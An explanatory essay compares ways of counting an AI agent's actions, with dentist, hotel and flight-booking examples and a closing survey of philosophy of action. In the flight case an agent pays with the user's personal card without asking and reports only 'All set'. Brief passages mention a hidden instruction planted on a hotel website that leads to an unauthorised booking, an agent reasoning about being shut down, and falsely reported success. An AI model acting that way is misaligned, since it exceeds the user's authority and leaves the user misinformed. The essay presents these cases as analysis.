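# Defining an AI agent's actions by their effects on people

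## What an AI agent does, and three ways to count its actions

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. A thermostat fits that description, and so does a program that books flights. The booking program does a lot of computing that nobody notices, and it only occasionally changes something outside itself, such as by sending a message or taking money from an account.

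Researchers disagree about which of these events are the program's actions. The *effects-based definition* includes only outcomes that someone can perceive and that matter to people or their surroundings. The *boundary-based definition* includes everything the agent sends into its environment, whether or not it matters to anyone. The *computation-based definition* also includes internal steps such as reasoning. People who build agents, test them or write rules for them have to choose among these definitions whenever they decide what to check, even though the disagreement is partly about words.

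### The textbook picture

The usual starting point is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, an agent is anything we can regard as having sensors, with which it perceives its environment, and actuators, with which it acts on that environment. The environment is everything outside the agent, including the people it deals with. A human being perceives with eyes and ears and acts with hands and a voice. A robot perceives with cameras and acts with motors. A software agent receives keystrokes and network packets, and acts by displaying things on a screen, writing files and sending packets.

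An agent's actions do not include what happens between its sensors and its actuators. Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour by a function that assigns an action to every possible history of perceptions, and they distinguish this function from the program that computes it. They write that even a pocket calculator could be viewed as an agent that receives "2 + 2 =" and chooses the action of displaying "4", though they add that this hardly helps anyone understand calculators. In this example, only the display counts as an action, not the adding. They also judge an agent's success by the states its environment goes through, because an agent that graded itself by its own opinion could reach a perfect score by deluding itself.

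In a 1999 chapter also called *Intelligent Agents*, Michael Wooldridge gives each agent a "repertoire of actions", which represents its ability to modify its environment. He still counts an action when it fails to modify anything. A thermostat has the action "heating on", and if somebody has left the door open, the heater may make no difference to the room. Switching it on is still one of the thermostat's actions, though a failed one. Wooldridge's definition is therefore boundary-based, like Russell and Norvig's, because it counts what the agent puts out, whatever effect that has on the environment.

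### The loop of a language-model agent

Many current agents consist of a language model, which produces text, and a surrounding program that engineers call the harness. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found the word "agent" applied to everything from systems that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. The many-step kind runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes the stages of that loop in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent.

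The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's instruction, a list of the available tools and some facts about the computer it runs on. The model generates text from this prompt, often starting with a reasoning trace in which it works through the problem. It then produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something, such as search, pay or send. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the harness does this, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop may repeat hundreds of times for one instruction, and it stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin points out that the agent's output is "not limited to the assistant message", because the main product is often the code it has changed on the user's machine.

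What counts as an agent's output depends on where the agent ends. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the model and the harness working together. If the agent includes both, which is also the natural reading for a user, a reasoning trace stays inside the agent unless somebody displays it. If the agent were the model alone, every line of the trace would already be output, because it passes from the model to the harness.

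### One appointment, counted three ways

Suppose a user writes, "Move Tuesday's dentist appointment to next week. I finish work at five and need 25 minutes to get there." The clinic keeps its diary on a third-party booking system that neither the user nor the agent's maker runs. The agent has three tools, which look up an appointment, search for free slots and submit a change. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes very similar tools for an agent that moves airline bookings. That agent also has a tool for quoting the price of a change, and it may submit a change only after the customer explicitly approves it.

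For each fragment of text, the model multiplies and adds very large arrays of numbers, and none of this arithmetic reaches anyone. It produces a first stretch of reasoning, which concludes that the user can be at the clinic at 17:25 at the earliest. The agent looks up the Tuesday appointment, a 40-minute check-up, and then searches for free slots. The booking system returns Monday at 17:10 and Wednesday at 17:40. A second stretch of reasoning rules out Monday, because the user would arrive fifteen minutes late. The agent asks whether Wednesday suits, and the user says yes. The agent submits the change, the entry in the clinic's diary moves, and the agent reports this to the user.

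| What the agent does | Computation-based | Boundary-based | Effects-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the earliest arrival time | action | no | no |
| Looks up the Tuesday appointment | action | action | no |
| Searches for free slots | action | action | no |
| Rules out Monday | action | no | no |
| Asks the user about Wednesday | action | action | action |
| Submits the change | action | action | action |
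| Reports the change to the user | action | action | action |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **3** |

The boundary-based total of five includes the two look-ups, which matches ordinary usage among researchers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives fetching information from a website as an example of an agent's action, alongside clicking a button. The effects-based definition, formalized in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021), excludes the look-ups because they change neither the diary nor the user. It includes the question and the report because each changes what the user knows.

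The computation-based total, seven, depends the most on what counts as one step. Here a stretch of reasoning counts as one, as it does for designers of language-model agents who list written thoughts among the actions. Counting each multiplication as a step would give a number far into the billions, and the computation-based definition does not by itself settle which unit is right. The effects-based total can also change, though less. One could count the question, the change and the report as a single action, "moved the appointment".

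The definitions also give different counts when a request fails. Suppose another patient takes Wednesday at 17:40 a second before the agent's request arrives, and the booking system rejects the request. The agent has sent what it would have sent if the booking had succeeded, so the boundary-based count stays the same. But the agent has not changed the diary, so the effects-based count loses its most important item. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents and Environments*, discuss this problem using an agent that buys toilet paper. The agent may issue a command to buy 12 rolls at $2.10 but fail to buy them because the store has run out or the price has changed. Poole and Mackworth count the purchase as an action but not the command.

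Not every tool call leaves the agent, either. Codex has a tool named "update_plan" that, as Bolin describes it, only updates the agent's task plan. If we counted every tool call as a boundary crossing, we would include these internal updates.

### What depends on the count

The first difference between these counts is in what an agent has to get right. If the model had added wrongly and put the earliest arrival at 17:35, it would still have answered Wednesday at 17:40, and the user would have noticed nothing. A tester who checks only the diary would pass this run, while one who counts reasoning as action would find a mistake in it. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a test, which includes the reasoning and the tool calls, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the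 database. Anthropic says it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. It also tells testers to read transcripts, because without them nobody can tell an agent's error from a badly built test.

When the right outcome is no change, an agent graded by outcome can earn full reward even if it drafted a wrong action. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reports a run in which a customer asks to cancel a cheap air ticket that the airline's policy makes non-cancellable. The agent drafts the cancellation, but a rule-checking gate blocks it, and the agent then explains the policy and holds to it under pressure. It earns the full reward because the database has not changed. An effects-based list of actions for that run would include the explanations to the customer but not the drafted cancellation.

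That is a reason for logs to record more than effects. If the agent books the wrong slot because a look-up returned an old list, the cause is the look-up, which the effects-based definition leaves out. It is harder to decide whether the log should include the agent's reasoning, partly because that reasoning may not be readable. In Codex, as Bolin shows, the running record has an entry for each tool call and each result, but the entry for reasoning holds a short summary and an encrypted block, so a user who later wanted to know why the agent rejected Monday might find only a sentence or two.

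Whether an agent needs permission, by contrast, already depends largely on an action's effects. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained its web-browsing agent to ask before it finalises actions that "affect the state of the world", such as a purchase or an email. In OpenAI's tests the agent asked before every financial transaction and in 91 per cent of the cases where it should have, a figure the company considers an underestimate. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, the maker of a tool can label it as read-only or destructive. Software that trusts the label may skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one. In the dentist's case, the agent would do the look-ups without asking and wait for the user's approval before making the change.

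But somebody has to give permission before the effect exists, so they have to rely on a forecast of it. The protocol's maintainers warn that a supplier can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files. They also stress that a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can reach. For example, an otherwise harmless search through someone's email becomes dangerous if the agent can also send data out. Even the look-up at the clinic, which is accurately marked read-only, gives the clinic the user's name, because the label only covers changes to the clinic's records, not what the clinic receives.

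Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, list liability for agents' actions among the questions that rule-makers have yet to settle. They also rate agents by how much they can change their environment and how much that environment matters to human life and well-being, so a system that only recommends trades ranks below one that executes them. This makes consequence a matter of degree, whereas the effects-based definition needs a threshold, which is harder to defend. Moving a check-up by a day matters a little, and moving it by five minutes may not matter at all.

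Control is also split. In agents that run in a loop, Mitchell and colleagues observe, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to run, when and how. If the agent had moved the check-up to a morning when the user was at work, the user would have paid the clinic's fee for a missed appointment, even though the maker and the clinic might have done nothing wrong and the agent's log might have contained no errors. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that, with airline and retail agents, a well-documented booking can remain "unanswerable to the person who bears the cost" unless that person can find out which provider is responsible for review and what remedy there is. On this view, the same applies to people who never operated the agent.

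Such people present a difficulty that the table doesn't show. When the check-up moves, the booking system may offer the empty Tuesday slot to a patient on the waiting list and assign the Wednesday visit to a different hygienist. The user sees neither change, at least not before Wednesday, and the waiting patient will probably never learn that an agent was involved. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, described agents that fill in details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects", and much of what an agent does for a user consists of such details. The effects-based definition requires that an effect be perceivable but doesn't specify by whom or by when, so it leaves open whether effects the user never sees count among the agent's actions.

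The other open question is whether reasoning that changes nothing outside the agent counts as an action or only as preparation for one. Suppose the user closes the program just after the agent has correctly worked out the arrival time, but before it has sent anything. The boundary-based and effects-based counts are both zero, and the computation-based count is one.

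## A 2021 definition that ties actions to effects on people

In 2019 the European Commission published ethics guidelines under which AI systems should, among other things, prevent harm, treat people fairly and let humans intervene. Serafini and colleagues thought such guidelines too abstract for engineers to build from. In 2021 they tried to fix this by describing the parts of a "human-centered" AI agent, by which they mean any program or robot with AI components that interacts or collaborates with people. They exclude agents that compete with people. Their definition of an action is part of this description, not a general theory of action, which helps explain why it mentions people.

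### What the definition requires

Serafini and colleagues start from the textbook picture of an agent with sensors and effectors, and add that the agent and its environment are each in some state at every moment. Under their Definition 2, an agent's actions form a set A, and every action a in A has a set of effects, Eff(a), which describes a change in the state of the environment that is "directly relevant for the humans" in it. This adds a condition to a boundary-based definition, which could count whatever leaves through the effectors as an action.

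One of the paper's examples is a personal assistant that books a room at the Bellavista hotel. Before the booking the room is free, and afterwards the traveller has it. Eff(a) is the step from one state to the other, and the definition allows it to be deterministic, non-deterministic or probabilistic. If the hotel's site completes every valid request, Eff(a) is deterministic, because one starting state leads to one result. If another guest might take the room first, there are two possible results and Eff(a) is non-deterministic. It is probabilistic if each result has a known chance, say 95 per cent and 5 per cent.

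They class the booking as a physical action, along with a robot moving forward 10 centimetres, a car braking and an assistant buying 100 shares. "Physical" means only that the action changes the state of the environment, which includes a hotel's reservation list. An informative action, such as telling a person that a share price is falling, changes what somebody knows. So an assistant that books the room and then tells the traveller has performed two actions, and the booking counts even if the message never arrives.

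The document classifier is their clearest example of work that isn't action. They write that "classification without communication should not be considered as action", so a program that sorts a thousand documents without reporting the results to anyone has not acted. If it reports a document's category to the person who asked, the report is an action because it changes what that person knows. If it instead passes the result to a mail server, which deletes a message as spam, nobody has learned anything, but the mailbox has changed. Passing on the result would therefore be a physical action if the message mattered to its owner.

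### Why a decision alone does not count

They exclude decisions for the same reason. A decision changes only the agent's internal state, and the action is carrying it out. If an assistant chooses the Bellavista at noon and sends the request at one o'clock, it acts at one o'clock.

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), which offers a vocabulary for describing what agents do, starts from much the same facts as Serafini and colleagues but counts reasoning and deciding as actions. It includes reasoning even though it describes it as work on information the agent already has, which does not reach outside the agent. It includes deciding because a decision marks the point at which the agent commits itself. This vocabulary is sensible for someone reading through a run to find where it went wrong, but Serafini and colleagues want to know what an agent can do to people, and a commitment the agent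 never carries out has no effect on anyone.

Decisions are still open to scrutiny even though they aren't on the list of actions. Serafini and colleagues define an explanation as a representation of why the agent decided to execute a given action, in a form its recipient can understand and accept. They also allow requirements on how the agent reaches its decisions, such as learning from unbiased data. They want humans to be able to interrupt planned actions as well as actions under way, so someone must be able to object before an action has any effect.

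A more awkward problem is that no computation changes only the agent's internal state. A processor draws power and gives off heat, so each decision warms the room very slightly. That warmth is surely irrelevant to everybody in the room, but then the decision fails to count as an action because its effect is irrelevant, not because it happens inside the agent. Relevance is the one part of the definition that the authors leave undefined.

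### Where relevance does the work

Serafini and colleagues call relevance a "pre-theoretical notion", one that people already use without a theory of it. They think it would be hard to define formally, because something can become relevant through a long chain of causes.

They treat the mortgage as an easy case because an agent that grants one plainly does something relevant to the applicant. They call this the agent's "decision" to grant the loan, which is imprecise by their own standards, because a decision becomes an action only when the bank's system issues the offer or notifies the applicant.

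Under the 2021 definition, a system that steers a satellite cannot count as human-centred, although its choices might affect television viewers. The word "directly" in the definition excludes this effect, because the thrusters change the orbit and the orbit changes the signal before viewers are affected.

They treat a domestic robot that plugs itself in to charge as a case between these two. Plugging in may not directly affect anyone. But if the robot draws on the home's solar-powered battery, the person who lives there may be unable to cook dinner later. This chain is about as long as the satellite's, so length doesn't explain why they exclude the satellite but are only doubtful about the robot. A better explanation may be that the robot shares a house with the person it affects, while the satellite's controller doesn't deal with viewers at all. On that reading, "directly relevant" depends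 more on whom the agent deals with than on the length of the chain. They do not choose between these readings.

In the robot example, whether a movement is relevant also depends on the robot's surroundings. In a house on mains electricity, plugging into the same socket wouldn't affect dinner. An engineer listing the robot's actions would need to know how the house is wired and whether anyone will be home that evening, and the list could change even if the robot didn't. If the robot spent hours planning its cleaning route on power from the home battery, the planning would endanger dinner just as charging did, but only because of the electricity it used.

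The paper also applies the condition unevenly. It counts all of a robot's physical movements as actions because they change the robot's position. A robot that rolls 10 centimetres across an empty room has changed its position, but it is hard to name anybody for whom this is directly relevant. Definition 2 would therefore exclude a movement that the paper counts as an action.

There are still good reasons to leave relevance undefined. Any fixed test would have to specify how much of a loan, a dinner or a television picture is enough, and it would give absurd results near the threshold. But without a test, two competent people can list different actions for the same agent, which is a serious drawback for a paper meant to turn abstract guidelines into something engineers can check.

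### Failed attempts, inaction and old news

Definition 2 describes a repertoire, the set of things an agent can do. Serafini and colleagues say that an action should have a "tangible effect", meaning that the people or the environment should be in a different state afterwards if execution does not fail. Because of this condition about failure, "book a room" stays in the repertoire even on a day when the hotel is full. The condition doesn't settle whether a record of that day should include the failed booking attempt as something the agent did. In the dentist example, the effects-based count excluded the rejected request, which is the stricter choice.

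The strict option is of little use for stopping a bad action in time. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) deals with agents that operate a computer, and how to judge each proposed action before it runs, when nobody can yet observe its consequences. It defines an aligned action as one that serves the user's instruction rather than one planted in the environment, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as a step towards the task. The action doesn't have to succeed, as long as it is a genuine attempt. A click therefore counts as an action as soon as the agent proposes it, and the judgement can only take its predicted effects into account.

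Failures often have effects too. An agent that enters the wrong password several times may lock the user out of an account. It has then changed something the user cares about, even though it failed to log in. Definition 2 covers this well enough, because it does not require the effects to be the ones the agent was pursuing.

The definition handles deliberate inaction less well. A mortgage agent might decide not to answer an application and let the deadline pass, so that the applicant loses the house. The agent has sent nothing, and the loss came from the missed deadline and a seller who wouldn't wait, so under Definition 2 there was no action. Serafini and colleagues define an explanation as explaining a decision to execute an action, so there is also nothing to explain. A letter of refusal would be an informative action and would call for an explanation, though it might do the applicant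 less harm. Their framework could address this with a requirement that the agent answer every application. Silence would then breach the requirement, though it still wouldn't count as an action.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) handles the same difficulty by using two words, "action" and "behavior". "Behavior" is broader and includes timing, waiting and deliberate non-action as well as actions. By this usage, an agent that waits for the user's approval before moving an appointment is behaving well, even while it does nothing outside itself.

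Comparing the states before and after an action also fails when the action is meant to keep things as they are. If a robot steadies a ladder while somebody changes a light bulb, the ladder is upright before and after, so the comparison misses the action. A definition that counts it would have to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the robot, which is the kind of comparison that researchers on side effects have tried to make exact.

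Some messages tell people what they already know. Suppose an agent reminds a user of a dentist appointment on Wednesday at 17:40, which the user has just read about in their own calendar. An informative action works by changing somebody's knowledge, but this user already knew about the appointment. They may still have learned that the agent has the right date. A message may also affect someone without changing what they know. A tenth reminder teaches the user nothing but can irritate them, which is a change in the state of a human.

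Both answers make the agent's action depend on what was in the reader's mind, which, as Serafini and colleagues point out, the agent cannot observe directly. It would be simpler for someone keeping a log to record each message as an action and treat whether it informed anyone as a separate question.

### Perceivable and consequential effects

Perception matters to informative actions, because a message informs people only if they read it, but it plays no part in physical ones. The authors explain "tangible" as a difference between two states, which can exist without anybody touching or noticing it. The effects-based definition is narrower than Definition 2 because it also requires that someone be able to perceive the effect.

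Other accounts that put consequences first do not state this requirement either. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, write of agents' impacts on outcomes, whether or not anyone notices them. Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, ask for consequences, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for causal impact. The phrase "externally visible side effects" in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) sounds closer, but it only separates what happens outside the agent from its deliberation. Perceivability is best treated as a separate addition, which has to earn its place. The two conditions come apart in both directions:

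| | Consequential | Not consequential |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceivable** | An agent tells an applicant that the bank has granted the mortgage | A robot rolls 10 centimetres across a hall while its owner watches |
| **Not perceivable** | A clinical system gives one group of patients slightly worse advice, and no patient can tell | An agent sends a clinic's server the same search for free slots twice |

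The effects-based definition includes only the mortgage message. Definition 2 also includes the clinical advice, and the boundary-based definition includes all four. The clinical system is adapted from Zhang and colleagues, who warn that a medical agent can look safe in aggregate tests while performing unevenly across patient populations. Each patient sees their own advice but not the better advice that someone else received, though an auditor with thousands of records might well see the difference.

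"Not perceivable" therefore always means that particular people can't perceive the effect at a particular time. A booking whose details the user never sees makes it harder to avoid asking whose perception counts. The robot and the home battery raise the question of when, because the drain goes unnoticed at noon but everybody in the house notices it at dinner.

The best argument for requiring perceivability is practical. If nobody can notice an effect, nobody can confirm it, complain about it or check the agent's record of it. Without the requirement, a list of actions might fill up with purely conjectural effects.

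But some of the most serious effects are hard to notice because they weaken the skills people need to notice them. McKinlay and colleagues report a worry, raised by the philosopher Shannon Vallor in 2015, that long-term interaction with autonomous agents might weaken people's moral skills. The people affected would need those same skills to detect the loss. If they failed to detect it, it would be odd to conclude that the agents had done nothing to them. It would be more sensible to improve how such effects are measured than to adopt a definition that excludes them.

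### Consequences that accumulate, and consequences by degree

Zhang and colleagues set a different condition from Definition 2. They reserve the term "agent behavior" for goal-directed action that extends over time, responds to feedback and is "consequential for the human social systems" around the agent. They call effects consequential if those effects accumulate across individuals, groups and institutions and matter beyond the immediate interaction.

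Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Peru and gets the right answer. If they did not already know it, the answer changed their knowledge, so Serafini and colleagues could count it as an informative action. Zhang and colleagues treat a single reply only as evidence of how the model behaves. They count it as agent behaviour when it is part of a longer task or interaction, or when the setting is consequential.

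Zhang and colleagues' approach covers cumulative effects that Definition 2 misses. They mention political persuasion systems that are meant to present information neutrally but may still narrow the range of opinion or favour majority views, even if no single message does so noticeably. Definition 2 assigns effects to one action at a time, so an effect that appears only over thousands of messages has no obvious place in it. However, someone watching the first message cannot yet tell whether it will be part of anything consequential. Zhang and colleagues also pick out behaviour from among an agent's actions, which presupposes that some actions have no such consequences, so strictly speaking they have not offered a rival definition of action.

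Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who work with degrees and so need no threshold, rate an agent's "efficacy" on two scales. One is how much the agent can change, from nothing at all, through small and local changes, to nearly complete control. The other is the kind of environment. It may be simulated, or "mediated", where people have to turn the agent's output into real effects, or physical. Combining the two gives a score from E.0 to E.5:

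| Kind of environment | Agent can only observe | Small impact | Substantial impact | Nearly complete control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated by people | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The second scale is there because control is not the same as importance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention empowerment, a numerical measure of control that rates how much an agent's actions can influence what it will sense later. A robot alone in a sealed warehouse could score highly without affecting anyone.

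The grid oddly gives complete control of a simulated world the same score, E.3, as slight control of the physical one, even if the simulation has no people in it and somebody can reset it at will. The hotel assistant is hard to place because no human carries out its request and it touches no physical object. The scores are intended as rough guidance for use before deployment, and the authors expect others to adjust the weights. The scores also apply to whole agents, not single actions, so the domestic robot might get E.3 in every house, regardless of how its charging affects dinner.

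Actions can also be graded at a finer level. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, first sorts tools by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act. It then treats their consequences as a further attribute. Submitting feedback and submitting cryptocurrency trades both count as actions, but the feedback tool ranks lower because its consequences are smaller.

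This seems better than building consequence into the definition. Someone still has to draw a line, for example to decide when an agent must ask permission, but the line is then part of a particular rule. A bank and a toy maker can draw it in different places and still agree on what their agents did.

### Impact on outcomes and capacity for thought

All these accounts rest on the idea that an agent matters because of what it does to people, however much or little it thinks. McKinlay and colleagues apply this idea to risk in their review of 172 papers on value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. About a quarter of the papers cited Nick Bostrom, whose work on superintelligence concerns machines far more capable than people. The reviewers reply that the risk from misalignment comes from an agent's impact on outcomes, not its capacity for cognition, so superintelligence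 should not stand for the whole problem. They give the example of a system that pushes one group towards harsher jail sentences, which would do severe harm without needing to be especially clever.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* contains an older version of this idea. It holds that what an agent does matters "in the first instance", rather than whether it thinks at all. This leaves designers free to build agents with or without reasoning. Actions are only the starting point, however, as the paper then studies the program that produces them.

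The best objection to McKinlay and colleagues comes from a passage they quote with approval. Vamplew and colleagues argued in 2018 that the greater an agent's intellectual capacity, the harder it is to keep its behaviour aligned, and the larger the side effects when its behaviour is misaligned. If so, cognition helps determine impact.

Risk concerns what an agent will do, and its past effects are incomplete evidence of that. Suppose two agents have had identical effects so far, and neither has harmed anyone. One can work out that its operators might shut it down and that this would stop it from reaching its goal, while the other cannot represent shutdown at all. Researchers who study whether agents accept correction would rightly worry much more about the agent that understands shutdown.

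McKinlay and colleagues can accept most of this. A thought that never influences anything harms nobody, and greater capacity is dangerous because of the impacts it makes possible. Read as a claim about where the harm lies, their claim is correct, but it is no reason to leave an agent's reasoning unexamined.

Zhang and colleagues strengthen the objection by arguing that rules applied at deployment and training on human feedback mostly shape a system's outputs. A deeper fault, such as one in how the model represents minority views, can persist even when every output appears to comply.

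Their method for finding such faults still relies on behaviour. An investigator changes the agent's prompts, roles, goals and rules and sees which patterns remain. Those that survive all the changes probably come from the model's underlying representations or architecture, while those that shift probably come from the conditions of use. An investigator can therefore learn a good deal about what goes on inside an agent from its effects, but only by collecting them under many different conditions.

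Effects also don't show whether the agent had permission. According to *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), the harm in a tool call depends on whether it uses more authority than the user granted, and on whether the instruction came from the user or from text planted in a web page. Suppose an assistant books the same room at the Bellavista at the same price for two travellers, one who asked for it and one who didn't, because the assistant followed a hidden instruction on the hotel's website. Both bookings change the reservation list in the same way, so an investigator cannot tell from Eff(a) alone which one was unauthorized.

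## A flight booking whose details the user never sees

An agent can do what its user asked and still do something the user would have objected to. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on how people and agents should work together, gives an invented example. A user asks an AI agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent finds a suitable flight and tries to pay from the company's account, which has expired. Without asking, it then pays with the user's personal card, which the booking page has on file. It tells the user only, "Your flight is booked. All set."

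The message is true and the user has a seat on the plane, but they don't know that they paid for it themselves. Long and Chilton treat this as a problem of permission, because the agent took authority to book the flight as authority to decide how to pay. The example is also a good test of the word "perceivable" in the effects-based definition, because the user perceives only part of what happened, but other people and institutions could notice most of the rest.

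### Who could notice each step

Long and Chilton describe the booking from the user's point of view. The table adds who else would probably learn of each step in an ordinary online purchase.

| Step | Who could notice it at the time | How the user could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches for flights and picks one | The booking site | From the itinerary |
| It tries the company account, which has expired | The booking site, and perhaps the company's payment provider | From a log, if the agent keeps one |
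| It finds the personal card on the page | Nobody outside the agent | From a log, if the agent keeps one |
| It submits the booking with the personal card | The booking site, the airline and the card issuer | From the receipt or the card statement |
| The user gets a seat | The airline | From the agent's message |
| The user owes the card issuer the fare | The card issuer | From the card statement, or an alert on their phone |
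| The agent reports that the flight is booked | The user | By reading the message |

The failed payment is easy to overlook because it made no difference to the flight, but the company's account is still out of date and the agent hasn't told anybody. A colleague who books a trip the next day may run into the same problem, and their agent may solve it the same way.

The table also leaves out some people the booking affects. If the agent took the last seat at the lower fare, the next traveller to search for that flight pays more. They see the higher price but can't know that it was lower an hour earlier, or why it went up.

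### Four readings of "perceivable"

"Perceivable" could mean at least four things here: noticed by the user now, visible to the user if they check, noticeable to anyone affected, or noticeable through later effects.

If an effect counts only when the user notices it now, the booking is an action and the card swap isn't. Even the evidence for the booking is weak, because the user perceives only a message, and would have perceived the same message if the airline had refused the request and the agent had falsely reported success. A more serious problem is that the agent's list of actions would depend on how much it reports. Including the sentence "I used your personal card" in the message would add the charge to the list. A company could therefore make its agent appear to do very little by having it report less.

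It is more plausible to count whatever the user could find out by checking. The user can look up the reservation and read the card statement, so both the booking and the card swap count. But what counts then depends on which records exist and who can open them. The user can open a receipt in their inbox but not a log on the maker's servers. Long and Chilton want agents to make checking easy. They would have the agent replace "Your flight is confirmed" with a report that the flight costs $350 and lands half an hour after the user's deadline, next to a button for finding an earlier one.

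A user also needs some reason to check. Long and Chilton imagine someone who, after several successful trips, stops reading the full itinerary and looks only at the agent's summary. That person can still inspect the charge but is less likely to. Under this reading, they are no different from a user who reads every receipt.

Still more effects count if anyone affected can be the one who notices. The airline knows about the booking and the card issuer knows about the charge, so the booking and the charge both count, whatever the user does. We then have to decide whether people must notice only the effect or also its source. The card issuer probably cannot tell that an agent made the payment, because it looks like any other payment by the cardholder. If the issuer had to know that, the card swap would fail the test even though the issuer has a complete record of it. It seems better to require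 only that someone can notice the effect. The traveller who pays the higher fare is then a borderline case, because they notice the price but not the increase.

Under the last reading, the effect only has to show up later, such as when the card statement arrives, when the card reaches its limit and a hotel refuses it, or when the user spends an hour on a reimbursement claim. Long and Chilton point out that a workaround like this can also become routine. If the agent keeps proposing the personal card and the user keeps accepting it for convenience, the user ends up advancing money for the company's travel. This pattern would be visible in a year of statements but not in any single booking.

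| Reading of "perceivable" | The booking | The card swap | What it adds to "consequential" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed by the user now | Counts, through the agent's message | Does not count | A lot, since it excludes much that matters |
| Open to the user on inspection | Counts | Counts if the user can open a record of it | Something, depending on the records |
| Noticeable by anyone affected | Counts | Counts | Very little |
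| Noticeable through later effects | Counts | Counts | Nothing, unless there is a time limit |

The bottom row follows from what "consequential" means. A difference that matters to people or their surroundings will eventually affect somebody's money, time, health or choices, and somebody could in principle notice that. So if there is no limit on who notices or when, every consequential effect is perceivable, and requiring effects to be perceivable as well excludes nothing.

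Requiring that an affected person could notice the effect makes slightly more difference, because it excludes harms that the people harmed can't detect, such as when a clinical system gives one group of patients slightly worse medical advice. That makes the condition harder to defend, since most people would want these effects on the list.

### One action or three

So far the booking and the card swap have counted as separate items, and the agent's request to the booking site could be a third. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether cases like this contain several actions or one action with several descriptions.

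The standard example comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, which refills a house's water supply, which poisons the people who live there. Anscombe argues that he is performing one action, not four. In these circumstances, moving his arm is operating the pump, and it is also poisoning the household. Each further description takes in more of the circumstances, but the man doesn't have to do anything extra to make it true.

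Donald Davidson took the same view in 1963. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is at home. "Here I do not do four things, but only one," Davidson writes. *Act individuation and basic acts*, a seminar handout, makes the idea easier to accept by pointing out that someone can type on "the laptop" and on "the computer on my desk" without there being two computers.

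Suppose the AI agent books by sending the site a single request that contains both the flight number and the card details. On Anscombe's and Davidson's view, sending the request, booking the flight and charging the card are one action. The user who reads "Your flight is booked" therefore knows about the action that charged their card, but only as the booking, just as someone can know their neighbour without knowing that the neighbour owns the local bakery.

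This makes it unclear what the perceivability condition applies to. If it applies to actions, the charge meets it even on the strictest reading, because the user noticed the action that charged them. If it applies to effects, the seat meets it but the debt does not. The effects-based definition counts outcomes, so it has to apply the condition to effects, but then one request can add several items to the list. Definition 2 avoids this by giving each action a set of effects, so the seat and the debt can both belong to one request.

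Alvin Goldman defended the opposite view in 1970. For Goldman, an act is a person's having a certain property at a certain time, and two acts are the same only if the person, the property and the time are all the same. Sending the request, charging the card and booking the flight are different properties, so they are three different acts. Goldman connects such acts through a relation called "generation". Flipping a switch generates turning on the light because it causes the light to come on. Putting an arm out of a car window generates signalling because a rule makes the gesture count as a signal. Sending the AI agent's request would generate acts in both ways. It charges the card by causing a transfer, and it books the flight because the airline's rules treat a confirmed request as a reservation.

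Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, sets out three objections that Goldman and others raised against the one-action view. Their examples are a man who shoots somebody and a person who turns on a light:

- Pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, but it sounds wrong to claim that the killing caused the gun to fire.
- People turn on a light by flipping a switch, and they don't flip a switch by turning on a light. Nothing can stand in a one-way relation like that to itself.
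- If the man shoots at noon and the victim dies at midnight, the shooting comes twelve hours before the death. The killing doesn't seem to.

Pfeifer defends the one-action view and argues that Goldman's theory does no better on the causal objection. On Goldman's account, the killing consists in the man's causing a death. But pulling the trigger also causes the death, so it isn't clear what makes the killing a different act.

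The objection about time matters most to anyone who keeps a log. Suppose the agent sends the request on Friday and the card issuer records the debt on Monday. It would be odd to write that the agent charged the card on Monday, when it may not have been running. Defenders of the one-action view usually answer that the action ended on Friday, and that on Monday it became possible to describe it as having put the user in debt. This is convenient for a log because the engineer can write one entry for Friday's request and add descriptions as the consequences become known, without inventing actions for days when the agent did nothing.

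The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby draws on both sides by distinguishing an action from the things someone does in performing it. When Mary flips a switch and turns on the light, she performs one action but does two things. Similarly, the booking agent sent a request, booked a flight and charged a card in one action, and the user heard about only one of these three things.

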